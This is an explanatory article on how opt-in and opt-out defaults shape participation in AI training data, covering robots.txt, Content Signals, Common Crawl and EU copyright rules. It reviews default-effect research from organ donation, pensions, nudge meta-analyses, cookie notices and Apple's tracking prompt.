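# Opt-in and opt-out rules for AI training data: how the default changes who takes part

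## What opt-in and opt-out mean when AI developers collect data

AI developers train their models on large collections of text, images, sound and records, most of which other people made for other purposes. A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT learns from web pages, books and computer code, and often from what users type into the product. The people who made this material can agree to its use, refuse it or do nothing, and most do nothing. The effect of a consent rule therefore depends largely on its default, the outcome that applies when a person does nothing.

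Under an *opt-in rule*, a developer may use data only if the person or site owner takes a step to agree. Under an *opt-out rule*, the developer may use the data unless the person or site owner takes a step to refuse. For example, a chatbot company that wants to train on its users' conversations might put a tick box for consent in the account settings. The rule is opt-in if the box starts empty and opt-out if it starts ticked. The *participation rate* is the share of users whose conversations are available for training, and the *default effect* is any difference in this rate between the two rules that comes only from whether the box starts ticked.

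The company could also drop the preset and use an *active choice* design, in which the user must press yes or no before going on. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) gives an example from the web. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. An active choice design still needs a default for people who never reach the question, such as the owner of a domain that predates it.

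Sometimes the law gives rightholders no choice. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), a copyright law, requires member states to let universities, other research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text, sound, images or data, if they have lawful access to the works. Rightholders cannot reserve their works against this use, and the directive provides no compensation for it. They may protect the security of their servers, but only with measures that do not undermine the exception. A university can rely on the exception while working with a private partner, but a research institute cannot if a company controls it and could get preferential access to the results.

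Not all authors use these terms in the same way. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) write "opt-in by default" for using whatever is online unless somebody objects, which is an opt-out rule in the sense above. Their label describes a person's starting position, while "opt-out rule" describes the step the person has to take.

### Three routes into a training set

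Data reach a model by different routes, and the power to refuse lies with different people on each.

| Route | Who decides | Where the setting sits | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled web pages | The site's administrator | A file on the web server, usually robots.txt | Crawlers may fetch the pages |
| Conversations and posts on a company's own service | The account holder, within the options the company offers | Account or privacy settings | The company's preset applies, and often it allows collection |
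| Records that third parties hold, such as hospital files | The holder of the records, and the patient where the law gives patients a say | A consent form, a national register, or a contract between holder and developer | It varies with the country and with whether the records identify anyone |

The administrator of a website is often not the author of its content. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) summarises a 2024 meeting that the Internet Architecture Board, which works on the long-term design of the internet, held with AI companies, publishers and civil society groups. Participants pointed out that the administrator of a social media site may not let contributors state their preferences fully, or at all. A preference in robots.txt also does not carry over when somebody copies the text to another site.

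When a company collects data on its own service, it chooses the default setting, the wording and where the switch appears, and it benefits if users agree. By default, many AI tools collect data on how people interact with them, according to *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation. A public post on a social network can be collected in two ways at once. The network may train its own model on the post under the user's account settings, while other developers crawl the public page. The relevant signal for those developers is the network's robots.txt file, and the user's account setting may have no effect on them.

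Patients may not know how their hospital records are used. In the United States, federal health-privacy rules let a hospital share records without asking the patient once it has removed the identifying details. In England, patients can register a national opt-out from the use of their confidential records for research and planning, and the records of those who do not register remain available for approved projects. A patient may therefore be able to opt out of the use of a confidential record but have no choice about a version with the identifying details removed.

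### robots.txt, Content Signals and Common Crawl

An *AI crawler* is a program that fetches web pages for an AI developer, as GPTBot does for OpenAI, or for an archive that developers use. The usual means of refusing one is *robots.txt*, a plain text file at the top level of a website. Martijn Koster devised the method in 1994, when the crawlers that worried site owners belonged to search engines. Three lines are enough to refuse two AI crawlers:

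```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The first two lines name the crawlers. The slash in the third stands for every path on the site, so neither crawler should fetch anything. The formal specification is *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. Under it, a crawler looks for a group of lines with its own name. If it finds none, it follows the group with an asterisk in place of a name, and if that is missing too, no rules apply to it. A site with no robots.txt file is also open to every crawler by default, but if a server failure prevents the file from being delivered, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed.

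This design has two weaknesses. First, the site owner has to know each crawler's name, and a new crawler may enter until someone adds it to the file, unless the file already blocks all crawlers it does not name. Participants in the workshop that Nottingham and Krishnan describe complained that publishers must study each AI company's policy and keep watching for new companies. Second, compliance is voluntary. Koster and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and Cloudflare warns customers on the help page for its *robots.txt setting* that some operators may disregard the file.

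robots.txt also deals only with access. An owner who wants to appear in search results but not in training data has a problem if one crawler serves both purposes. For this case Cloudflare (2025) introduced *Content Signals*, a line in robots.txt that states allowed uses:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

Of the vocabulary's three terms, *search* covers building an index and showing links with short excerpts, *ai-input* covers feeding a page into a model while it answers a question, and *ai-train* covers training or fine-tuning. The line above omits *ai-input*, which under Cloudflare's policy neither grants nor restricts permission for that use. Cloudflare is now testing another field for what a crawler's operator may store and reproduce. Like the rest of the file, the signals express a preference and do not block access.

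A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, is drafting a common vocabulary along similar lines, though it has not reached consensus. The draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), gives each use of a page one of three values: allowed, disallowed or unknown. A use is "unknown" when no preference has been stated, and the draft leaves open what a developer should do in that case. A developer who treats "unknown" as a yes runs an opt-out rule, and one who treats it as a no runs an opt-in rule. When statements conflict, the most restrictive one applies. Under an opt-out rule, each additional party who may attach a statement to a page can therefore withhold data, but cannot release data that another party has withheld.

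Many developers supplement their own crawls with *Common Crawl*, a non-profit foundation's public archive of web pages, which Lawenda calls the main source of web data for training AI models. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl. Site owners can refuse the archive's crawler, CCBot, by adding two lines to their robots.txt file, which Common Crawl's *CCBot* page gives as `User-agent: CCBot` and `Disallow: /`. Common Crawl also accepts legal requests to opt out and publishes a register of them. Because so many datasets start from the archive, pages from a site that blocks GPTBot but admits CCBot can still reach any developer who downloads the files. Blocking CCBot, however, also keeps a site's new pages out of a collection that researchers and archivists use.

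A refusal in robots.txt takes effect at a crawler's next visit and does not remove copies that developers already hold. Hutiri and colleagues consider an opt-out ineffective once a model has learned from the work. Nottingham and Krishnan report that some workshop participants worried particularly about older material. Someone who stopped blogging in 2012 left no stated preference about language models, so an opt-out rule makes their blog available for training.

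### How defaults stack

Several defaults can apply to a single web page at once, and each can reverse the one beneath it. The lowest is copyright. Under the Berne Convention, the international copyright treaty, a work is protected automatically when someone creates it, so anyone who wants to copy it generally needs permission, which is in effect an opt-in rule. Bersh argues in *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne* that European law has reversed this principle for text and data mining.

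Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive permits anyone, including companies, to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless rightholders have "expressly reserved" that use. Under Article 4(3), they must do so "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online content. The EU's later AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations, but courts still disagree about which wording qualifies.

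So the law replaces an opt-in rule with an opt-out rule. Most site owners do not write their own robots.txt, however, so the companies that host their websites add a second default. Lawenda describes Shoptet, a platform for online shops with many customers in the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Its preselected settings allow search, leave AI answers unset and disallow training. A shopkeeper who never opens the settings page has therefore refused training, and one who wants to contribute text to AI models must change the setting. For these shops, the legal opt-out rule works as an opt-in rule. Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a signal that an intermediary sets on a user's behalf, and notes that it is legally unsettled whether such a preset counts as the rightholder's own decision.

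Some invented numbers show how much a platform can move. Take 1,000 sites under a legal opt-out rule, and assume that one owner in twenty ever changes a preset, whichever way it points. Without any platform default, 50 owners refuse and 950 sites remain available. Now let a platform that hosts 300 of the sites preset a refusal. Fifteen of its customers switch training back on, 665 of the other 700 owners do nothing, and the total drops to 680. Not one owner has changed their mind about AI. In general, if a share *h* of sites sits on refusing platforms and a share *c* of owners changes presets, the participation rate is

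*P* = *hc* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *c*).

The formula applies only if owners are as ready to opt out as to opt in. But an owner who resents AI companies may try harder to find the switch than one who is mildly content to help them, and a forecast would then need two values of *c*.

Platforms that write no signal matter just as much, because their customers' sites stay open to crawlers without any decision by the owners. Those owners may be no more willing than the shopkeepers on Shoptet. The rule that applies to a site in practice depends on what a crawler would find in the file if the owner did nothing.

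### Representative of whom?

The participation rate measures how much of the possible data a developer gets, but not whose data they are. *Representativeness* is how closely the make-up of the collected data matches that of a target population, which must be stated for the term to mean much.

How representative a dataset is depends on the population it is meant to represent. If nearly all of a chatbot company's Czech users leave training switched on, the conversations it collects will closely represent its Czech users. They may still be a poor match for all speakers of Czech, because people who never use the chatbot contribute nothing under any consent rule. They would be an even worse match for all published Czech text, because people do not chat the way they write novels or court judgments.

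Lawenda finds that popular websites refuse AI training far more often than ordinary ones and treats the two as different populations. A collection could include nearly every site in a country but lack many of the pages that people there read most. A high participation rate therefore does not rule out *selection bias*, the error that arises when participants differ from non-participants. Not every developer wants a representative collection, however. Developers deliberately filter out spam, for example, which makes a collection less representative of the web.

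Anyone choosing a consent rule, or predicting its effects, can first forecast the participation rate under each default, and then who will be missing from a named target population. Once a rule is in force, they can measure what people and sites have done, and then trace how the missing data affects the model's behaviour. The choice between rules comes last, because losing a tenth of the data might not harm a model, or it might remove most of what the model could have learned about one subject.

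## How strongly a default changes what people choose

Forecasting participation under a consent rule requires estimating how many people will change the default and in which direction. Psychologists and economists have studied this since the 1990s for insurance, pensions, organ donation and electricity contracts. Applying their results to AI training is an extrapolation, and it is safer when people's reasons for keeping the default in those settings also hold for AI training.

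### Why people keep the preset option

One reason people keep the default is that switching takes effort: they have to find the form, understand it and fill it in. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes how Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. If effort is the main cause, each extra menu people must go through to reach the training setting should raise participation under an opt-out rule and lower it under an opt-in rule, and the default should have little effect when switching takes one click.

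Inattention is a separate cause from effort, because a person who never sees the question isn't avoiding the work of answering it. If inattention contributes to the default effect, an email or a full-screen notice should shrink that effect even if the switch stayed where it was. Haste may work in a similar way. *The Limits of Defaults*, by White and colleagues (2021), reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample. Presetting the desired action helped more when people decided quickly, and made little or no difference when they took longer. People probably decide quickly when a consent pop-up interrupts them as they are about to ask a chatbot a question.

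People may also read the preset as advice from whoever chose it, so the default effect depends on that party's reputation. If a web host opts its customers out of AI training by default, they may think the host is protecting them. Users who notice that a chatbot company gains from opting them in by default may ignore the advice or do the opposite.

The last cause is that people treat the preset option as something they already own. Switching then feels like a loss, and people tend to give losses more weight than equal gains. Someone whose conversations have stayed out of training for two years loses something when the company reverses the default, so they should be more likely to object than a newcomer who sees the same ticked box.

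### Organ donors and pension savers

In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published an online experiment in which 161 people imagined they had just moved to a new state. The state's default was not to be an organ donor for one group and to be a donor for another, while a third group had to choose without a default. The share who agreed to donate was 42% under the opt-in rule, 82% under the opt-out rule and 79% with an active choice. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can explain little of the gap. Most participants seem to have been willing to donate, but the opt-in default kept many of them from agreeing to do so.

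Johnson and Goldstein also compared consent to organ donation across European countries. They counted people as consenting if they had registered as donors in opt-in countries, or if they had not refused in opt-out countries. Consent ranged from 4.25% in Denmark to 27.5% in the Netherlands across four opt-in countries, and from 85.9% in Sweden to 99.98% in Austria across seven opt-out countries. The Netherlands had 15.8 million people, and its government had sent out more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but the rate did not change.

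Part of this gap comes from how consent is counted. Someone who has never thought about organ donation counts as consenting in Austria and as refusing in Germany. Actual donations differed much less. Johnson and Goldstein analysed the years 1991 to 2001, allowing for differences in transplant infrastructure, education and religion, and estimated 14.1 donors per million people under opt-in rules and 16.4 under opt-out rules, a rise of 16%. Consent doesn't always lead to a donation, because families can object, doctors may hesitate to act on a default, and an organ may not match any recipient. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the field, treats presumed consent as one factor among many.

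Countries with different organ donation rules also differ in other ways that can affect donation rates. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, therefore followed six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 and compared them with 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by an average of 1.21 per million people, or 7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The estimates for single countries ranged from a rise of 5.22 in Argentina to a fall of 3.25 in England, which switched in May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Living donors fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%. One reason may be that people believed more strongly under an opt-out rule that there were already enough organs, as the same team found in surveys and experiments.

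The registration figures are the closer parallel to AI training, because no relative or doctor has to approve before a company's software copies a conversation into a training set. A default can therefore determine nearly the whole outcome. But the donation figures show that a high registration rate may be weak evidence of willingness. If a company reports 98% participation under an opt-out rule, that figure includes everyone who did not refuse, whether or not they wanted to take part.

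Pension saving resembles data collection in that contributions leave an employee's pay without any further decision. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a large US company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan unless they declined. Choi, Laibson and colleagues report that participation among new hires rose by 48 percentage points. Fifteen months after the change, participation across the whole company had risen by only 11 points, because the company did not enrol existing staff automatically. If the new hires account for the entire rise, they made up a little under a quarter of the workforce (11 ÷ 48 ≈ 0.23). An AI company that changes the default only for new accounts should likewise expect its overall participation rate to change more slowly than the rate among new users.

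### The average default effect

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared an opt-in condition with an opt-out condition. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the opt-out rule raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points.

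For yes-or-no outcomes the team calculated *d* with an arcsine transformation, which in its standard form is

*d* = 2 arcsin √*P*<sub>out</sub> − 2 arcsin √*P*<sub>in</sub>,

where *P*<sub>out</sub> and *P*<sub>in</sub> are the participation rates under the two rules. A forecaster who knows one rate can use the formula to estimate the other. If 20% of users opt in, an effect of 0.68 implies 52% participation under an opt-out rule, and if 5% opt in, it implies 29%.

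These forecasts are far below the rates that people often associate with opt-out rules. The effect in Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment is about 0.86 on this scale, but the contrast between Germany, at 12%, and Austria is 2.4. If only one person in twenty changes a setting, whichever option is the default, the effect is 2.2, more than three times the average. A likely reason for the gap is that participants in an experiment usually have the question in front of them, while the owner of an account may never open the settings page. However, Jachimowicz and colleagues found no reliable difference between laboratory and field experiments, so where a study takes place does not explain the gap by itself.

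The effects varied widely around the average. Of the 58 effects, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative, meaning that fewer people chose the option when it was the default. About 98% of the variation reflected differences between the studies rather than sampling error.

Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and, less certainly, smaller ones on environmental choices. Two trained coders also rated how likely each study's design was to make people read the default as advice, treat it as something they already owned, or keep it because switching took effort. Effects were larger where advice or ownership played a role. Effort made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied it much, and none resembled Chile's change from a tick box to a notary. Even with all these factors in the model, unexplained differences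 between studies accounted for 92% of the variation.

### How far to discount it

Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which can inflate the average of published results. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this bias and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. Filling the apparent gaps raised their estimate to 0.80. They advise caution because such tests are unreliable when studies differ as much as these do.

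The wider research on nudges gives more cause for doubt. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that leaves all of them open, and defaults are one type. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined more than 200 studies and estimated an average effect of 0.43 after correcting their data. Their estimate for defaults, made before the correction, was 0.62. They also found signs of publication bias and calculated that the overall average would fall to 0.31 if the bias was moderate and 0.08 if severe.

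Two teams then re-analysed the data. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) combined several statistical models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that predicted the data best. Their adjusted average effect was 0.04. For "structure" nudges, which include defaults and techniques such as changing the range of options, they estimated 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.43, and the data hardly favoured either an effect or no effect. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one.

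The choice among these numbers matters a great deal to a forecast:

| Estimate | *d* | Opt-out participation if 20% opt in | Opt-out participation if 5% opt in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues, defaults | 0.68 | 52% | 29% |
| Mertens and colleagues, defaults | 0.62 | 49% | 26% |
| Maier and colleagues, structure nudges, most precise results | 0.23 | 30% | 11% |
| Maier and colleagues, structure nudges, all results | 0.12 | 25% | 8% |

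The other team, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), used three methods in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and obtained adjusted averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They still named defaults as an exception to their pessimism, but they based this on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so the exception adds no independent evidence.

The near-zero averages are also disputed. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the observed effects are positive, and that the adjusted models reach an average near zero by assuming that true effects are spread symmetrically, with half of them negative and most of those unpublished. The same data would also fit a pattern where most nudges have small effects and a few have large ones. A different method, applied only to the positive results, gives an average of 0.37,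 with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This average leaves out the nudges that backfired, so it doesn't describe nudges as a whole. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) uses the same studies and concludes that p-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result, may have offset some of the publication bias.

Newer and broader reviews also report small averages. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covers 269 meta-analyses and reports an average effect of 0.17, or 0.06 after adjusting for publication bias. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, most of them of low quality, in which the adjusted effect of nudges was indistinguishable from zero. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*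 (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. All three reviews either mix defaults with other methods or give them only a small part, so they give more reason to doubt published averages in general than to expect an effect of any particular size from a consent screen.

Government trials avoid part of the problem of publication bias, because researchers can also obtain the unsuccessful ones. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) found that nudges raised uptake by an average of 8.7 percentage points in academic journals but by only 1.4 points in trials run by two US government nudge units. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) objects that such averages combine results that cannot sensibly be compared. A more specific problem for consent rules is that DellaVigna and Linos left trials of defaults out of their main sample. They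 report that adding these trials hardly changes the result, but that could be either because there were few of them or because defaults had weak effects.

Publication bias can inflate an average of small, noisy experiments, so it is a good reason to distrust 0.68 as a forecast for a question that people see and answer. However, it is unlikely to explain a 48-point rise in pension enrolment at one company. Where a preset takes effect without any further step and people have little reason to revisit it, the gap between opt-in and opt-out is likely to be well above the experimental average.

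### When defaults fail

Defaults should matter less to people who already know what they want. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the weaker effects on environmental choices, though they did not directly measure how strong participants' preferences were. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, reports that people's response to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. This supports using separate switching rates for people who object to AI training and people who do not mind it.

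Distrust can weaken a default's effect or reverse it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever set them, and other work in which an opt-out default led fewer people to take the preset option. Explaining a default may make people more likely to keep it. *Transparent by choice* (2022) reports two online studies, with 198 and 163 participants, in which researchers preselected one of five groups of surveys for people to complete. In the first study, 61% kept the preselected group when the researchers gave no reason for it, 57% when they said the law obliged them to explain it, and 94% when they said they were explaining it voluntarily. In the second study, the shares were 44%, 53% and 71%.

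The first study overstates the benefit because the voluntary message also had larger type and a coloured frame. The second made both messages equally prominent and found a smaller difference. The participants' pay did not depend on which survey they chose, so they had little at stake. According to the paper, disclosure may not help when the preset's purpose conflicts with a person's interests, as it often does in commerce. Telling users "we preselected this because your chats improve our product" could lead fewer of them to take part.

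The evidence is less clear on whether making it easy to switch weakens the default effect. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, the default still affected choices when people could switch with one click, and *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) found that preselecting refusal doubled the odds of refusing. Easy switching removes one reason people keep a default, but they may still overlook the question or take the preset as advice.

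### Forecasting from a consent screen

A simple model helps to combine these findings. Let *a* be the share of people who make a decision of their own, and *w* the share of those people who want to take part. Everyone else keeps the preset. The participation rates are then

*P*<sub>in</sub> = *aw* and *P*<sub>out</sub> = *aw* + (1 − *a*),

and the gap between them is 1 − *a*. The average gap of 27 points in the yes-or-no experiments corresponds to *a* = 0.73. If half of the people who decide want to take part, participation would be about 37% under an opt-in rule and 64% under an opt-out rule. On a settings page where only a tenth of users make a decision, the same preferences give 5% and 95%.

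The model assumes that a preset does not change what anyone wants, which is not quite right. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, the opt-in and opt-out results imply *a* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.70, but 79% agreed when everyone had to choose. Either the people who kept the preset were more willing to agree than those who decided for themselves, or the preset influenced some of the decisions.

The features of a screen then move the forecast as follows:

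| Feature | Opt-in participation | Opt-out participation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The setting is on a page that few people open | Down | Up | Inference from pensions and donor registers |
| A prominent question with time to think | Up if people are willing | Down if some object | Experiments by White and colleagues |
| Extra steps to change the preset | Down | Up | Plausible, but effort had no measurable effect in the meta-analysis |
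| Users trust whoever chose the preset | Down | Up | Experiments and coders' ratings |
| Users distrust a company that benefits from their consent | Down | Down | Experiments on distrust, extended to data |
| Most users already have firm views | Closer to the share who are willing | Closer to the share who are willing | Mostly indirect evidence |

A small pilot is a better guide than any of the averages. Jachimowicz and colleagues recommend adding a group that must choose without a preset, which shows how many people say yes when everyone has to answer. To estimate *a*, the company also needs to test the real screen under both presets, with users who come across it as they normally would. A test that sends every participant straight to the settings page would not show how many people never open it on their own.

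## Participation rates when people are asked to share data

Until a pilot has run, a forecaster has to start from the rate that an earlier request achieved. Under opt-in rules alone, the share of people who agreed to requests for personal data has ranged from under 0.1% to 99%, so the forecast depends largely on which earlier request the forecaster chooses. Much of this variation comes from how people encountered the request. Some comes from how the rate is calculated. A request reaches part of its audience, some of those people answer, and some of those who answer agree. A published consent rate may be a percentage of the whole audience, of the people reached, or of those who answered, often with no indication of which.

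### Requests to stay in touch

Two often-quoted figures on privacy defaults, 48% and 96%, come from a study that asked people for permission to contact them. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) asked members of an online survey panel whether they wanted to hear about more health surveys. Of those who had to tick "Notify me about more health surveys" to agree, 48.2% did so. Of those who had to tick "Do NOT notify me" to refuse, 96.3% left the box unticked. The study split 277 participants across four versions of the question, and all of them already took surveys by choice. These two versions differed in wording as well as in default.

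Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated a follow-up experiment from the same paper with 1,920 Americans and found no default effect: 61.1% agreed under opt-in and 60.5% under opt-out. But the wording had a large effect. With "Notify me", 88.6% agreed under opt-in and 93.1% under opt-out. With "Do NOT notify me", where people had to answer "no" to take part, the shares were 33.6% and 27.6%. So most participants answered "yes" to either wording, and many of them may have missed the "NOT". A switch labelled "Do not use my data for training: yes/no" could produce figures that are just as hard to interpret.

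The same team also reran Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation experiment and found a much smaller default effect. In the rerun, 62.5% agreed under opt-in, 69.7% with an active choice and 73.5% under opt-out. The gap between opt-in and opt-out was 11 points, compared with 40 in the original. When people see the question and can answer with one click, the smaller gap is the safer starting estimate of the default's effect.

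### Cookie notices

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) recorded how 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site responded to different cookie consent notices. Cookies are small files that let websites and advertisers recognise a browser. One of the three experiments compared nine notices, each shown to about 4,000 people. When the notice listed purposes or companies with empty boxes, fewer than 0.1% of visitors allowed everything, and between 1% and 4% allowed at least one item. When the boxes were already ticked, about 30% of visitors on phones and 10% on desktop computers allowed everything.

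These visitors still had to press a button for the ticks to count, so a pre-ticked box was weaker than a true opt-out rule, which counts doing nothing as consent. Most people did nothing, and about 85% of the site's visitors normally left within ten seconds. A notice in the bottom left corner got a response from 37% of visitors, while a bar across the top got one from only 3%.

Among visitors who submitted a choice on a notice that listed purposes, 0.16% accepted everything when the boxes started empty and 83.55% when they started ticked. Utz and colleagues compared this with 3 million decisions logged by Cookiebot, which supplies such notices to about 2,000 sites. The shares there were 5.59% with empty boxes and 98.84% with ticked ones. These figures leave out people who ignored the notice, so the 98.84% would greatly overestimate acceptance of a pop-up that most people dismiss.

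A cookie notice, like a consent pop-up in a chatbot, interrupts people who came for something else. But a passing visitor to a shop's website has no account and little interest in how the site develops. So the participation rates for notices with unticked boxes are best treated as a minimum for requests that make people choose from a list.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt, part of a policy called App Tracking Transparency, has one button to allow tracking and one to refuse it, with neither preselected. People who see the prompt make an active choice, and Apple treats everyone else as having refused, so the policy as a whole is an opt-in rule. Previously, apps could track any adult who had not switched tracking off in the phone's settings.

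Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, measured the change with data from a company that bids for advertising space. On 1 April 2021, advertisers could track 74% of the US advertising traffic on Apple devices. A year later they could track 17%, even though 36% of the people whom apps asked had agreed. The later figure is a product of four shares:

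0.93 (adults) × 0.54 (had not refused for the whole device) × 0.93 (saw a prompt) × 0.36 (agreed) ≈ 0.17.

The device-wide switch caused the second-biggest loss, after the refusals themselves. People who had used it to turn tracking off accounted for 21% of adult traffic before the change and 46% afterwards. Kraft and colleagues suggest that repeated prompts may have annoyed people into refusing once for all apps. They also point out that people who refuse this way never see a prompt, so the people who do answer one are a more willing group. The 36% figure would therefore be too high for a population in which everyone had to answer. Tracking fell less in most of the other 18 countries they studied, by an average of 46 percentage points, with the smallest drop, about 24 points, in Indonesia.

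Published "opt-in rates" for this one prompt differ mainly because their authors count different things. Bauer, in *ATT Opt-In Rates*, compared three methods in the weeks after the launch:

| What the rate counts | Early result |
|---|---|
| Active users of all apps, once for each app they open | 4% to 13% |
| People who answer the prompt | About 37% |
| Advertisements shown with a tracking identifier | 15% to 30% |

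Companies that sell advertising measurement usually quote the agreement rate among people who see the prompt. Rosenfelder's *Redefining ATT opt-in measurement* reports a rate of 40% in AppsFlyer's data, or 30% when people who cannot see the prompt because of their age or phone settings are included. Agreement was 45% when the prompt appeared after someone had begun using the app and 36% when it appeared at the start. Rosenfelder attributes the difference to growing trust, but people who disliked the app may also have left before the later prompt appeared.

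Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates* (2025) reports that an average of 35% of people shown Apple's tracking prompt opted in. The rate was 14% for education apps and 50% for sports games, and 27% in Australia and 50% in Brazil. The average rose to 38% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Adjust's *Mobile app trends* (2026). IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall* gives earlier Adjust figures of 16% in May 2021 and 25% in the company's 2022 report, although part of that rise may reflect changes in who was counted.

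The wording of a prompt also affects how many people agree. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) randomly showed 11,000 adults in the United States and Britain either the prompt Apple imposes on other companies, which uses the word "tracked", or the one Apple uses for its own personalised advertising. The tracking prompt lowered agreement by 12.4 percentage points. Rates in Europe may soon change, because Apple is introducing a redesigned full-page prompt in five EU countries with iOS 27.2, as Rijo (2026) reports in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*. Apps there may ask again a year after a refusal, which gives some people a chance to change their minds.

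The app-tracking prompt is probably the closest comparison to a prompt from an AI company. In both, a business asks its own users for data it profits from and offers little visible benefit in return. A request to train a model might get somewhat more people to agree, though, because tracking across other companies' apps sounds more intrusive than improving a product.

### Advertising opt-outs and browser signals

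The useful measure under an opt-out rule is how many people find the control and use it. Since 2010, the US advertising industry has placed a small "AdChoices" icon on advertisements, linking to a page where people can refuse targeted advertising. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du found in 2020 that 0.23% of US advertisements on one exchange went to people who had opted out. The tool stored each refusal in a cookie, so anyone who cleared their cookies was opted back in without noticing.

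Apple's device-wide switch served a similar purpose to AdChoices, but 21% of adult traffic came from people who had used it, roughly ninety times the share for AdChoices. The two populations differ, but Apple's control was also a single lasting setting on the phone, while AdChoices sent people from an icon to an external page. A company that predicts "almost nobody will opt out" is assuming that its control will be as obscure as the AdChoices icon.

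Global Privacy Control is a browser signal that tells every site a user visits not to sell or share their data. California treats it as a legally valid opt-out. Its backers have claimed more than 50 million users, but that total includes both people who switched the signal on, as Firefox requires, and people whose browsers send it by default, as Brave and DuckDuckGo do. Among Brave users, the rate mostly reflects their choice of browser. There is no good estimate of the share of all web users who turned the signal on themselves, so it can't be used as a baseline for how often individuals refuse. California will require browsers to offer such a setting from January 2027, and the number of people who use it will depend on where browser makers put it.

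### Surveys that ask for more

Survey organisations often ask permission to match people's answers to government records. In 2006 the US Census Bureau changed the rule for its Current Population Survey from opt-in to opt-out. Consent rose to nearly 100%, after up to 30% of people had refused under the old rule. Lipps, Lauener and Tresch (2025), in *Asking for Panel Consent in Web Surveys*, take these figures from a 2012 dissertation by J. A. Fulton, who also compared several surveys and found average consent of 69% under opt-in and nearly 100% under opt-out. Record matching resembles AI training in that an organisation reuses data people supplied for another purpose, but these people had already agreed to an interview with a government agency.

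Lipps and colleagues ran an experiment at the end of a Swiss election survey, asking 4,655 people whether researchers could contact them again each year. 60.0% agreed under opt-in, 63.1% with a yes-or-no choice and 70.8% under opt-out. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. People who left the box for further contact empty were asked a second time, which probably raised the opt-in rate. Almost three in ten refused under opt-out, far more than in most of the other cases, perhaps because agreeing meant more work for them later.

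The team also measured how closely the people who agreed resembled those who did not. They used the R-indicator,

*R* = 1 − 2*S*(*ρ*),

where *ρ* is each person's predicted probability of agreeing and *S* is the standard deviation of those probabilities. A value of 1 means that everyone was equally likely to agree. For political interest, education and opinions of the survey, the opt-out group scored best, at 0.664, followed by opt-in at 0.614 and choice at 0.549. For the other social and demographic traits the order reversed, with 0.822 for opt-out, 0.881 for opt-in and 0.897 for choice. A rule can therefore make a sample more representative in one respect and less so in another. Lipps and colleagues favour opt-out because researchers can correct more easily for traits that official registers already record.

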